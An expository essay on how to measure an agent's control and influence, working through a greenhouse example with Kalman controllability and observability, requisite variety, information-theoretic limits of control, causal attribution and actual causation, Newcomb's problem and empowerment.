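If the link from air to soil weakens to 0.02, so that the soil keeps 0.98 of its own temperature, the rank is still two and the greenhouse is still controllable. But warming the soil by one degree in two steps now takes inputs of 50 and −45, and the first would kill the plants.

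With more time, the weakly linked greenhouse can do what the original does, even if the air may never go more than five degrees above the target, but it needs thirteen steps instead of two. More time doesn't always make up for a weak heater, though. At each step in the original greenhouse, the new gap between air and soil is 0.7 times the old one, plus whatever the heater adds. If the heater is limited to 0.3 degrees a step, the gap can approach the point where the soil is one degree warmer than the air but never reach it, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 = 1.

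By Kalman's general result, a controllable system with limited inputs can return to zero from any state, given enough time, if disturbances would hold steady or die away by themselves. If disturbances grow, it can return only from a limited region. Suppose a compost heap's excess temperature grows by a tenth at each step and a fan can remove at most one degree per step. At ten degrees of excess, the heap gains exactly what the fan can remove, so above that point the fan can never bring the temperature back down.

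One input can sometimes steer two things, even though there are fewer controls than things to steer. A single heater that warms two unconnected rooms equally can bring each to its own temperature if one room loses heat faster than the other, but not if the rooms are identical. Kalman gives an example like the identical rooms, in which one input feeds two identical units and can't steer them separately, however it is divided between them.

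How often the agent can act also matters. If an agent applies a constant push to an undamped oscillating system for one full cycle, the system ends up where it started. An agent that can change its push only once a cycle therefore can't steer the system, though it could if it were able to change the push at any time.

### Working out what the sensors don't show

A system is *completely observable*, in Kalman's sense, if a finite run of outputs is enough to work out its whole state. *Controllability and observability*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, gives the matrix to check, which has the rows *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable if and only if this matrix has rank *n*.

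If the greenhouse's only thermometer is in the air, then *C* = (1, 0) and *CA* = (0.9, 0.1). The rank is two, so two air readings are enough to work out the temperature of the soil. For example, if the thermometer reads 0 and then 0.1 with the heater off, the extra warmth can only have come from the soil, which must have started at 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1.

But if the second reading was 0.1 too high, the soil was really at 0, because working backwards through a link of 0.1 multiplies the error by ten. A system can therefore be observable in principle while its readings are useless in practice, just as it can be controllable in principle but need inputs that nobody could supply.

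The heater reaches the soil through the 0.2 link, and the thermometer registers the soil through the 0.1 link. Cutting one or both gives all four combinations:

| | Soil warms air | Soil doesn't warm air |
|---|---|---|
| **Air warms soil** | Controllable and observable | Controllable, not observable |
| **Air doesn't warm soil** | Observable, not controllable | Neither |

This symmetry is a case of Kalman's Principle of Duality. Every linear system has a *dual*, which we get by transposing *A* and exchanging the roles of *B* and *C*. A system is controllable if and only if its dual is observable. In the greenhouse, where the heater and the thermometer are both in the air, the dual is the same greenhouse with the two links exchanged. We can therefore test a system for observability by applying the controllability test to its dual.

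An agent's efficacy is hard to judge in the top right-hand case, because the agent can have effects that neither it nor anyone sharing its sensors could discover. The heater warms the soil, but no experiment with the heater and the air thermometer would reveal this. Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that, in general, the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable.

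### Acting blind and using feedback

Controllability guarantees only that, for each starting state, some series of inputs will bring the system to the target state. The series may differ from one starting state to another, so for a single policy to work from all of them, the agent has to find out which state it is starting from.

Engineers call an agent's control *open-loop* if its inputs don't depend on the state of the system, and *closed-loop*, or *feedback*, if they do. A heater on a timer is open-loop and a heater on a thermostat is closed-loop. For the greenhouse, the rule

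*u* = −1.7*a* − 3.3*s*

brings both temperatures to zero in two steps from any start. Kalman did not assume that a good controller would use feedback. He required that it bring every state to zero in as few steps as possible, and proved that only a rule of this kind does so.

If the soil starts at 1 and the air at 0, the rule gives inputs of −3.3 and then 2.8. A timer set to those two inputs would work equally well. But if the soil starts at 2, the timer leaves it 0.66 degrees too warm, whereas the feedback rule doubles both inputs and still reaches zero. If somebody leaves a door open halfway through, the rule also corrects for that, from the next reading on.

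The rule needs the soil's temperature, which the air thermometer doesn't measure directly. The controller can leave the heater off for one step, work out the soil's temperature from two air readings, and then apply the rule. The whole process takes three steps. According to nLab, when a system is both controllable and observable, engineers can design the estimator and the feedback rule independently.

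### Requisite variety

How much an agent has to know, and how many different things it has to be able to do, are questions that go beyond linear systems. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, gave an early answer in his *law of requisite variety*. Let *V*(*D*) be the variety of disturbances, *V*(*R*) the variety of the regulator's responses and *V*(*E*) the variety of results, each measured as the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possibilities. Then

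*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*,

where *K* stands for *buffering*, the variety that the surroundings absorb without any response.

Suppose a greenhouse may be 0, 2, 4, … or 14 degrees too hot, which makes eight kinds of day, and opening a vent cools it by eight degrees. The best policy opens the vent on the four hottest kinds of day, which leaves the greenhouse 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees too hot. No policy could leave fewer than four results, because days that differ but get the same response still differ afterwards. In bits, the minimum is 3 for the eight kinds of day minus 1 for the vent's two positions, which is 2. If thick walls made each pair of neighbouring kinds of day have the same effect indoors, *K* would be 1 and two results would remain.

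Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects to the law's slogan, "only variety can destroy variety". A bacterium looking for food has only two actions, moving randomly at a higher or lower rate, yet these are usually enough to bring it somewhere good in a complicated environment. The inequality still holds in this example because many different starting points lead to the same result, which makes *K* large. But nobody can infer an agent's success from the size of its repertoire without knowing how much its environment helps.

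A large repertoire is also little use to an agent that can't tell which response to use. A controller with eight vent settings and no thermometer would still leave eight results. Principia Cybernetica Web's shorter entry, *Law of Requisite Variety*, gives a second reading of the law, in which the information an agent has limits the amount of appropriate selection it can make.

### What a bit of information buys

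Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd made that second reading exact. They measure uncertainty by Shannon's *entropy*:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely kinds of day have 3 bits, and a known fact has none. Let *X* be the state before the controller acts, *X*′ the state afterwards and *C* the controller's action. The *mutual information* *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits by which knowing the action would reduce our uncertainty about the starting state. It is zero for a blind controller. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

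*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′) ≤ Δ*H*(blind) + *I*(*X*; *C*),

where Δ*H*(blind) is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve. Each bit of information about the system therefore buys at most one further bit of reduction in its uncertainty.

In the simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can flip it or leave it. Flipping it without seeing its position leaves both positions equally likely. A controller that sees the switch can make it always end at 0 by flipping it only when it is at 1, which removes one bit of uncertainty using one bit of information. If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, the controller gets 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. A different device that forced the switch to 0 would remove the whole bit without sensing anything, so information would not improve the result.

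A sensor that is *always* wrong leaves no uncertainty either, because the switch always ends at 1. The controller has reduced the entropy as far as possible but missed its target every time. Touchette and Lloyd claim only that limiting entropy is necessary for control, and acknowledge that it is not sufficient.

The proof rests on one observation. Consider only the occasions on which a sighted controller takes some particular action *c*. On those occasions it does just what a blind controller that always took *c* would do, except that the starting state has the distribution *p*(*x* | *c*) instead of *p*(*x*). So it can't reduce the entropy of *that* distribution by more than Δ*H*(blind). Averaging over the actions gives

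*H*(*X*′ | *C*) ≥ *H*(*X* | *C*) − Δ*H*(blind).

Since *H*(*X*′) is at least *H*(*X*′ | *C*), and *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *C*) is the mutual information, the bound follows.

It follows only if Δ*H*(blind) covers every possible starting distribution, a condition that Touchette and Lloyd spell out in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. *Proof Explained*, an online walk-through of the theorem, illustrates why with a machine that holds a string of five binary digits. The controller enters a guess. A correct guess resets the machine to 00000, while a wrong one makes it jump at random to one of the other 31 strings. Suppose the machine starts with one of two equally likely strings, so that *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. A controller that knows which one it is removes that bit. A blind controller does best by guessing one of the two, but it is wrong half the time, and the resulting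 random jumps raise the entropy to 3.48 bits. One bit of information therefore makes the final entropy 3.48 bits lower than a blind controller could make it from the same start. The theorem still holds, because a blind controller can keep the entropy at zero from a known starting string, so Δ*H*(blind) is 0. But if we compare two agents that start from the same uncertainty, as most people would, it is false that one bit of information allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

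*Do-Divergence* describes a related bound based on a fairer comparison, between a sighted controller and a blind one that takes each action just as often but without observing the system. The relative entropy between their results is at most the mutual information. With the machine, the sighted controller gets 00000 every time and the blind one gets it half the time, so the relative entropy is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit, which equals the information used.

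An observer can also use the original theorem in reverse, to infer from an agent's success how much information it must have. The inference is often weak. In a gentler version of the machine, where a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, a controller that sees the first four digits of a completely random string cuts the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind controller could remove at most 1 bit, so the observer can conclude only that this controller has at least 1.17 bits of information, when it actually has four.

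Some systems constantly produce new uncertainty, so a controller has to keep measuring them. If small differences double at every step, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic system in which a number *x* becomes *rx*(1 − *x*) at each step, with *r* = 3.7825. From step 50 on, their controller adjusted *r* slightly whenever *x* came close to 0.7355, and *x* settled there. When they switched the controller off at step 150, *x* began jumping erratically again.

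### Two meanings of "controllable" and "observable"

The switch is perfectly observable and perfectly controllable in the engineer's sense. Yet in a Cartesian frame no event is both. The two claims are compatible, as we can see by writing the switch as a frame. Let 01 be the world in which the switch starts at 0 and ends at 1, and so on:

| | Starts at 0 | Starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 00 | 11 |
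| Flip it | 01 | 10 |
| Make it 0 | 00 | 10 |
| Make it 1 | 01 | 11 |

The agent can observe whether the switch *starts* at 0 (the event {00, 01}) and control whether it *ends* at 0 (the event {00, 10}). Engineers use "controllable" to describe a quantity, here the position of the switch, which has one value before the agent acts and another afterwards. The agent learns the first value and sets the second. A frame contains only facts about a whole history, not a quantity that changes during it, and each fact already includes a time.

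*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), which sets out a related theory of time and agency, builds this into its definition of observing. An agent observes an event only if the agent's choice can't affect whether the event happens and makes no difference to anything the agent cares about when the event doesn't happen. The choice of what to do *if the switch starts at 0* meets both conditions for the event "the switch starts at 0". A choice that can change where the switch ends fails the first condition for "the switch ends at 0".

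Duality also works differently in control theory and Cartesian frames. Engineers turn controllability into observability by exchanging inputs and outputs. Garrabrant notes that Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, which are tables whose rows and columns can also be exchanged. But exchanging them in the first umbrella table, where the agent can't see the rain, gives an agent that controls the weather and still can't observe whether anyone carries an umbrella.

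The dates also matter because an engineer's observation may come too late to use. An engineer can work out from two air readings how warm the soil was at the *first* reading, and so calls the soil's temperature observable. But the heater's first input can't depend on that temperature, because the second reading doesn't exist yet. In a frame that begins with that first input, "the soil started above the target" is therefore not observable. It becomes observable in a frame that begins one step later, when the controller has both readings and can still act on them.

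## Attributing observed outcomes to an agent

The simplest way to estimate an agent's influence is to compare how often an outcome follows each of its actions, but this can suggest an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose that half of all days are sunny, and that the greenhouse vent opens on 90% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones. The plants grow visibly with probability 0.8 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a cloudy one, whatever the vent does. Of the days with the vent open, 90% are sunny, and of the days with it shut, only 10% are. So

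P(growth | open) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

P(growth | shut) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

Someone reading the records might credit the vent with 40 percentage points of growth. But if we set the vent ourselves, its position no longer depends on the weather:

P(growth | do(open)) = P(growth | do(shut)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

The sun is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome, like the potassium deficiency that makes Cheryl eat bananas and get migraines. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses the example of a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so smokers would get cancer more often even if smoking were harmless.

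One remedy is to compare days with the same weather. On sunny days, the plants grow with probability 0.8 whether the vent is open or shut. This comparison requires a record of the weather and of any other common cause. The other remedy is to toss a coin each morning to decide the vent's position, which works even if nobody has identified the sun as a common cause.

### Agents that experiment on themselves

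A learning agent can randomize its own actions to test what they affect. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) study simulated robots that receive many readings, some of which their actions can't affect. They define an agent's *causal sphere of influence* as the set of readings whose later probabilities change under some intervention on its actions.

An agent can't reliably identify the readings it affects by checking which ones are associated with its actions. Suppose a hidden cause with a standard deviation of 1 drives both the action and a reading the action doesn't affect, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each. The action also moves a second reading one for one, but with noise of standard deviation 1. If all these quantities are normally distributed, the action shares about 2.8 bits of information with the reading it doesn't affect and only 0.5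 bits with the one it does.

The method compares 80 runs under an ordinary policy with 80 runs of random actions, and keeps only the readings that behave differently in the two sets. In 11 of 12 settings, an agent trained on those readings did about as well as one given only the right readings from the start. In the hardest version of an arm-reaching task, it scored 907, compared with 925 for the agent given the right readings. An agent given every reading scored 8, and one that selected readings by shared information scored 13. On one walking task, though, the agent that kept every reading did better, scoring 902 against 792 with the filter.

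The method needs about 32,000 trial steps, half of them with random actions. Random actions are harmless in a simulation, but a physical robot would need safeguards.

### Influence that comes and goes

An agent's influence over an object can change from moment to moment. A robot arm can push a block only when the block is within reach. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to detect such moments. They divide the state of the world *S* into parts, such as the arm and the block, and write *S*′ⱼ for the next state of part *j*. Their definition of being "in control" comes to this:

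Suppose an agent in state *s* picks its action *A* at random, giving every action a nonzero probability. The agent is in control of *S*′ⱼ in that state if *S*′ⱼ depends on *A* given that *S* = *s*.

What they call control is only influence, since an arm that can knock a block away may be unable to put it anywhere in particular. They prove that the choice of random policy makes no difference to the answer, as long as every action has some chance, so they use a policy that makes all actions equally likely. Their measure is the mutual information between the action and what happens next to the object:

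*C*ʲ(*s*) = *I*(*S*′ⱼ; *A* | *S* = *s*).

For example, suppose an arm has four equally likely moves. If the block is out of reach, no move affects it and the measure is zero. If exactly one of the four moves would push the block, the measure is 0.81 bits.

A neural network learns to predict the object's next position from the current state and the action. The system compares the predictions for 64 randomly chosen actions and registers influence if they differ by more than some threshold. Seitzer and colleagues tested this on a simple sliding task and on a simulated arm that picks up objects. They measured the probability that the method scores a random moment with influence higher than a random moment without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the method achieved 1.00 on the first task and 0.97 on the second. Checking only for contact gave 0.89 and 0.79, probably because an arm that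 isn't touching an object may still be able to reach it within one step. For the arm, the answers treated as correct came from a rule of thumb about how far it could move in a step.

Seitzer and colleagues then used the measure as a reward in training. An arm rewarded only for influence learned within 2,000 attempts to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air. When they added the same reward to an ordinary task, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times as fast. *CAIMAN* (2025) later used the measure to encourage mobile robots to seek situations where they can push objects.

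The method assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which rules out hidden confounders. If a network were trained on the greenhouse records without weather data, it would predict growth with probability 0.75 for an open vent and 0.35 for a shut one. The measured influence would be 0.12 bits, although the vent has no influence on growth. If the training data included the weather, the measured influence would be zero.

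### What an agent could do and what it did

Seitzer and colleagues point out that, under their approach, a block's position still depends on the action when an arm beside the block moves away from it, because another action would have pushed the block. The test therefore detects whether the arm could influence the block at that moment, but not whether it did.

*Did I Do That?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) separates *controllable* effects, which an agent could have changed, from *controlled* effects, which it actually brought about. Let *e*(*a*) be the change that the agent observes after action *a*. The change is controllable if some other action *ã* would have led to a different one, so that *e*(*ã*) ≠ *e*(*a*). By this test, a block staying still beside an idle agent is a controllable effect if the agent could have moved it. To find the controlled effect, we have to subtract a baseline,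 which is the change that would normally have happened.

Doing nothing is the obvious baseline, but it isn't always neutral. In an example from Corcoll and colleagues, an agent stands near a bomb that is about to explode. It loses health if it moves left or stays where it is, but not if it moves right. If it moves left and we compare this with staying, the action made no difference to its health, although the agent could easily have avoided the injury. They propose the average over all available actions as the baseline instead:

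controlled effect of *a* = *e*(*a*) − average of *e*(*ã*) over all actions *ã*.

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. On a sunny day in the greenhouse, the afternoon temperature is 26 °C with the vent open and 34 °C with it shut. If the controller opens the vent, the effect on the temperature is:

| Baseline | Temperature under the baseline | Effect of opening the vent |
|---|---|---|
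| Vent shut | 34 °C | −8 °C |
| Average of the two settings | 30 °C | −4 °C |
| What the controller usually does on sunny days | 26 °C | 0 °C |

No measurement of the greenhouse could show which baseline is right. The first suits an engineer who wants to know how much the vent helps, and the last suits a supervisor checking whether the controller did anything unusual. Even "doing nothing" can be ambiguous. If a spring pulls the vent open whenever the motor is off, the vent will open when the controller does nothing.

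The average is also a flawed baseline because it depends on how many options the agent has. Suppose the agent near the bomb can only move left, stay or move right, and only one of these avoids the damage. The average loss of health is then two thirds of the damage, so moving left accounts for only one third of it. If there were ten ways to escape, moving left would account for five sixths, although the injury would be just as bad. Corcoll and colleagues describe the normal outcome as no change in health, but the average is close to that only when most options are safe. They acknowledge that their baseline is far from ideal and that what people consider normal depends on the context.

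Their neural network estimates the average without trying every action. One branch predicts the next change without receiving the action as input, and the other, which does receive it, supplies the part the first branch couldn't predict. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the parts of the picture marked as controlled predicted changes in particular objects. In a game with a randomly moving spider, the score was 1.0 for the agent's own movement and 0.35 for the spider's, which should be low. In a game where buttons switch on distant lights, the score for the lights was 0.93, compared with 0.41 for an earlier method trained to predict the agent's action from what changed. Such a method can usually predict the action from the agent's own movement, so its training does little to make it detect the lights.

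### Outcomes with several sufficient causes

Baselines also cause trouble when something else would have produced the outcome anyway. Lawyers often use the *but-for* test, under which *A* caused *B* if *B* would not have happened but for *A*. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) repeats a standard counterexample in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the test implies that Suzy's throw didn't cause the bottle to break.

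*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes *preemption* as a case in which two causes could each have produced the outcome, but only one operates and the other is prevented from operating. In *overdetermination*, both causes operate and either would have been enough. For example, lightning and an arsonist's match may both set fire to a dry forest.

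Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation*, the causing of one particular event by another, in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's simpler version of 2015 has three conditions. *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. *X* = *x* and the outcome both happened;
2. there is a (possibly empty) set of other variables *W* such that, with *W* held at the values it actually had, the outcome would not have happened if *X* had taken some other value *x*′;
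3. no smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the first two conditions.

When *W* is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. To apply the definition to Suzy and Billy, we need variables for who throws and for whose rock hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit. In fact, both threw and only Suzy's rock hit. If we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, *no*, and suppose that Suzy hadn't thrown, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we suppose instead that Billy hadn't thrown, Suzy's rock still hits, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

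In the forest fire example, neither the lightning nor the match is a cause by itself, because the other would have started the fire without it. The two together are a cause, and each is part of that cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself.

The earlier versions also let us set *W* to values that it never had, which sometimes gave strange results. Halpern describes an election that candidate A wins over candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If we add a third candidate who gets no votes, the updated 2005 version makes the two votes *against* A causes of A's victory, because we may imagine enough of A's supporters switching to the third candidate for those two votes to matter. Under the 2015 version, those two votes are not causes, but any eight of A's seventeen votes together form a cause, since at least eight would have had to switch to B to change the result.

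An agent can be an actual cause of an outcome without having any influence over whether it occurs. Suzy broke the bottle, but she couldn't affect whether it broke, because Billy was going to throw too. Similarly, if the gardener waters the plants because of the controller's message but would otherwise have watered them an hour later, the message caused the watering without affecting whether the plants got water. We therefore can't infer an agent's efficacy from a list of outcomes it caused, or what it caused on a given day from its efficacy.

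### Objections to the definition

The verdicts depend on which variables we include. Without variables that record whose rock hits, Suzy and Billy are in the same position as the lightning and the match. Halpern shows that if we add a variable that records whether the match started the fire *without* lightning, the lightning becomes a cause and the match isn't even part of one. He regards this as an advantage, because the choice of variables expresses what we care about. But two investigators who agree on all the facts can then blame different agents.

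Some models give results that hardly anyone would accept. In one of Halpern's examples, a railway engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin and the train arrives. If the model has one variable for whether the train is on the left track and another for whether it is on the right, we may hold "on the left track" at *no* and suppose she hadn't flipped the switch. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so in this model, flipping the switch caused it to arrive.

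Halpern and others deal with such cases by excluding situations less normal than the actual one, such as one where a train vanishes from the track. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) adds that people sometimes judge two situations differently even though their causal models have the same structure, which is another reason to consider normality. But an investigator who appeals to normality must again choose a baseline, which the causal model alone doesn't provide.

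Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, objects to how philosophers and computer scientists have developed definitions of actual causation. They adjust a definition each time they find an example it gets wrong, although people's intuitions about the examples conflict. He starts instead from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. He makes this idea exact in several ways and derives twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition. This gives Halpern's definition some independent support, but Beckers thinks another of the twelve is better. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), he derives a further definition from the purpose of causal judgements, namely communicating and learning causal models. It gives almost the same verdicts as a definition he had reached earlier.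 Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one.

### Solo, mediated and coupled influence

When many agents act at once, testing them one by one can attribute the outcome to none of them. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) study agents that move on a grid, such as robots and pedestrians, and measure how much other agents' moves restrict what a given agent can do without a collision. Each agent can stay still or move one to four squares in any of four directions.

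Let *n*ⱼ be the number of moves open to agent *j*, given what everyone else actually does. Let *n*ⱼ(*G* → baseline) be the number that would have been open to it if the agents in group *G* had made their expected moves instead, which in these simulations means staying put. The *feasible action-space reduction*, or FeAR, that *G* imposes on *j* is

FeAR(*G*, *j*) = [*n*ⱼ(*G* → baseline) − *n*ⱼ] ÷ [*n*ⱼ(*G* → baseline) + *ε*],

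where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A single agent *i* is a group of one. George and colleagues use this quantity to define three basic types of influence:

- Agent *i* has *solo* influence on *j* if FeAR(*i*, *j*) > 0.
- Agent *i* has *mediated* influence on *j* if FeAR(*i*, *j*) = 0 but, for some non-empty group *G* of other agents, FeAR(*G* with *i*, *j*) > FeAR(*G*, *j*) > 0.
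- The members of *G* have *coupled* influence on *j* if FeAR(*i*, *j*) = 0 for every *i* in *G* but FeAR(*G*, *j*) > 0.

In one example, three agents move towards one another. Agent 1 alone takes away one of agent 2's moves, agent 3 alone takes away none, and together they take away two. Agent 1 therefore has solo influence on agent 2, and agent 3 has mediated influence on it. Agents 1 and 2 have coupled influence on agent 3, because they restrict it only together.

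A corridor produces the same pattern for agent 2, who stands at the closed end and has five possible moves: staying put or moving one to four squares. Agent 1 steps into the third square and agent 3 into the fourth, which leaves agent 2 three moves. If agent 1 had stayed out, there would have been four, so FeAR(1, 2) = 1/4. If both had stayed out, there would have been five, so the group's FeAR is 2/5. If only agent 3 had stayed out, agent 1 would still have blocked the way, so FeAR(3, 2) = 0. "Mediated" here means that agent 1's obstruction hides agent 3's. In the usual sense, agent 3 would act through agent 1, as the greenhouse controller acts through the gardener.

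George and colleagues simulated a robot that crosses the path of seven pedestrians. When they tested agents individually, the robot appeared to restrict three of the pedestrians. When they tested groups, they found that it restricted all seven. They then simulated eight agents at a crossing, running 250 cases of each of three scenarios. Testing groups revealed the most additional influence when the agents crossed aggressively, less when they crossed in an orderly way, and the least when they moved at random. The additional influence generally shrank as the other agents got further from the affected one.

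The agents didn't learn or react to one another, so we can't conclude much about real crowds from these results. FeAR compares an agent's move with its expected move, which here is to stay put. An agent that stays put therefore has a FeAR of zero by definition, even if it is standing in a doorway that everyone else needs.

### Newcomb's problem

In all these cases, we can find out whether an agent made a difference by intervening on what the agent does. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, raises the question of whether we should intervene on the act at all. In the version in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), a Predictor examines the participant and fills two boxes before the participant chooses what to take. The Predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box and, if it expects the participant to leave that box behind, $1 million in an opaque one. Nobody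 can change the contents afterwards.

Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time. The participant's disposition affects both the choice and, through the prediction, the contents of the opaque box, so the causal graph resembles that of the sun, the vent and the plants. The probability that the opaque box holds money is 0.99 among people who take one box and 0.01 among people who take both. But if somebody intervened on the choice after the prediction, the probability would be the same whichever choice they set.

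Causal decision theorists conclude that the choice does not influence the contents, so they recommend taking both boxes. Their best reason is that the box is already either full or empty. If *p* is the probability that it is full, taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

Evidential decision theorists can agree that the choice doesn't cause the money to be there, but they deny that this settles what to do. In Sjölander's notation, they maximize E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility of people who choose *a*, instead of E(*U*(*a*)), the average if everybody had to choose *a*. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Their best argument is that people who reason this way usually leave with a million dollars, unlike people who take both boxes.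 Taking one box has the higher value whenever the Predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would have a controller open the vent to make the plants grow. An evidential theorist can reply that the controller's thermometer already indicates the weather, so its choice adds no evidence about the sun. This reply is not available in Newcomb's problem, because Neal's conditions specify that nothing the participant knows changes how likely the prediction is to be correct, given the choice.

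Functional decision theorists hold that the participant's *decision procedure*, not the physical act, has a kind of influence here. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed this view in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). If the Predictor works out what the procedure will recommend, the recommendation determines both the prediction and the choice, so the participant should decide as if choosing both. In the smoking case, by contrast, the gene doesn't depend on what the procedure recommends, so a functional theorist would smoke if smoking were pleasant and harmless. The best reason for the view is that it recommends the more beneficial choice in both cases. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also criticizes causal decision theorists for separating the act from the disposition that produced it, as if nothing had caused the act.

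Functional decision theorists have difficulty saying what would have been true if a fixed procedure had recommended something else, and which other processes would have changed with it. The answer is fairly clear if the Predictor runs a copy of the procedure, but much less clear if the Predictor relies on the participant's age and school grades.

All three camps can accept that changing a participant's *disposition* before the examination would change the contents of the box. If a participant's choice always follows their disposition, turning a two-boxer into a one-boxer raises the probability of the million from 0.01 to 0.99. A person who can train themselves beforehand can therefore influence the contents in the ordinary causal sense. The dispute concerns someone already standing in front of the boxes.

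Neal argues that even causal decision theory's answer depends on how the Predictor works. If the Predictor relies on statistical patterns, he recommends taking both boxes. But he thinks that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that the simulation might be conscious and unable to tell that it wasn't the real person. Choosing one box inside the simulation would cause the Predictor to fill the opaque box. If participants think they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and care only about how much the real person gets, taking one box has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 and an expected loss of 0.5 × $1,000. Neal concludes that causal decision theorists should take only the opaque box in this case.

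## Measuring how much an agent can affect

The greenhouse controller's effects on temperature and watering are measured in different units. Information theory provides a common unit, the bit, by treating an agent's actions as messages and calculating how much of each message reaches a later state of the world.

The calculation starts from *mutual information*, which Touchette and Lloyd used to measure what a controller knows about a system. Between an action *A* and a later result *S*′, it is

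*I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*),

where *H* is entropy and the second term is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the action. Mutual information alone is a poor measure of ability. It is symmetric, so a barometer shares information with the coming storm although it doesn't cause the storm. It also depends on habits. Someone who sits beside a switch all evening without touching it shares no information with the light.

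*Channel capacity* avoids both problems. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions would produce:

*C* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′).

To calculate it, we suppose that the agent has complete control over its actions, much as if someone were intervening on them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), define an agent's *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from its next *n* actions to what its sensors register afterwards. Four small cases show how this works:

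| | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty once we know the action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions, four distinguishable results | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Four actions, two distinguishable results | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Two actions, result flipped 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Pure observer of eight equally likely kinds of day | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |

In the first three rows, the agent chooses its actions so that every result is equally likely, which maximizes the value in each row. The observer may learn a lot, but its actions don't change what it sees.

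Capacity describes repeated use, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out. The 0.53 bits in the third row mean that, with a suitable code, a thousand noisy button presses could carry about 530 bits almost without error. The probability that a single press succeeds is a different quantity, which is 90% in this row.

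Maximizing over the probabilities of an agent's actions can change the result. Suppose exactly one of a robot arm's four moves would push a block. Seitzer and colleagues' measure is 0.81 bits, because they make all four moves equally likely. The arm's empowerment over the block is 1 bit, the maximum, which it reaches by making the pushing move half the time.

Klyubin and colleagues add that knowing the circumstances can increase empowerment. If we count only whether the greenhouse stays in its target range, the thermometer raises the controller's empowerment from 0 bits to 1.

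### Influence the agent can't sense

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single quantity that any organism could usefully seek, which they called empowerment. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Because the organism has to seek empowerment itself, they count only the influence it can perceive. If a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you never perceive any result of its firing, your control over that neuron adds nothing to your empowerment.

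This is reasonable for an animal, which can't exploit effects it never detects, but it is a bad way to judge how a machine affects everyone else. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so its empowerment leaves out the pushing. The greenhouse controller's empowerment likewise leaves out the neighbour's empty tank. To include such effects, an investigator has to measure the channel to the state of the world instead of to the agent's sensors.

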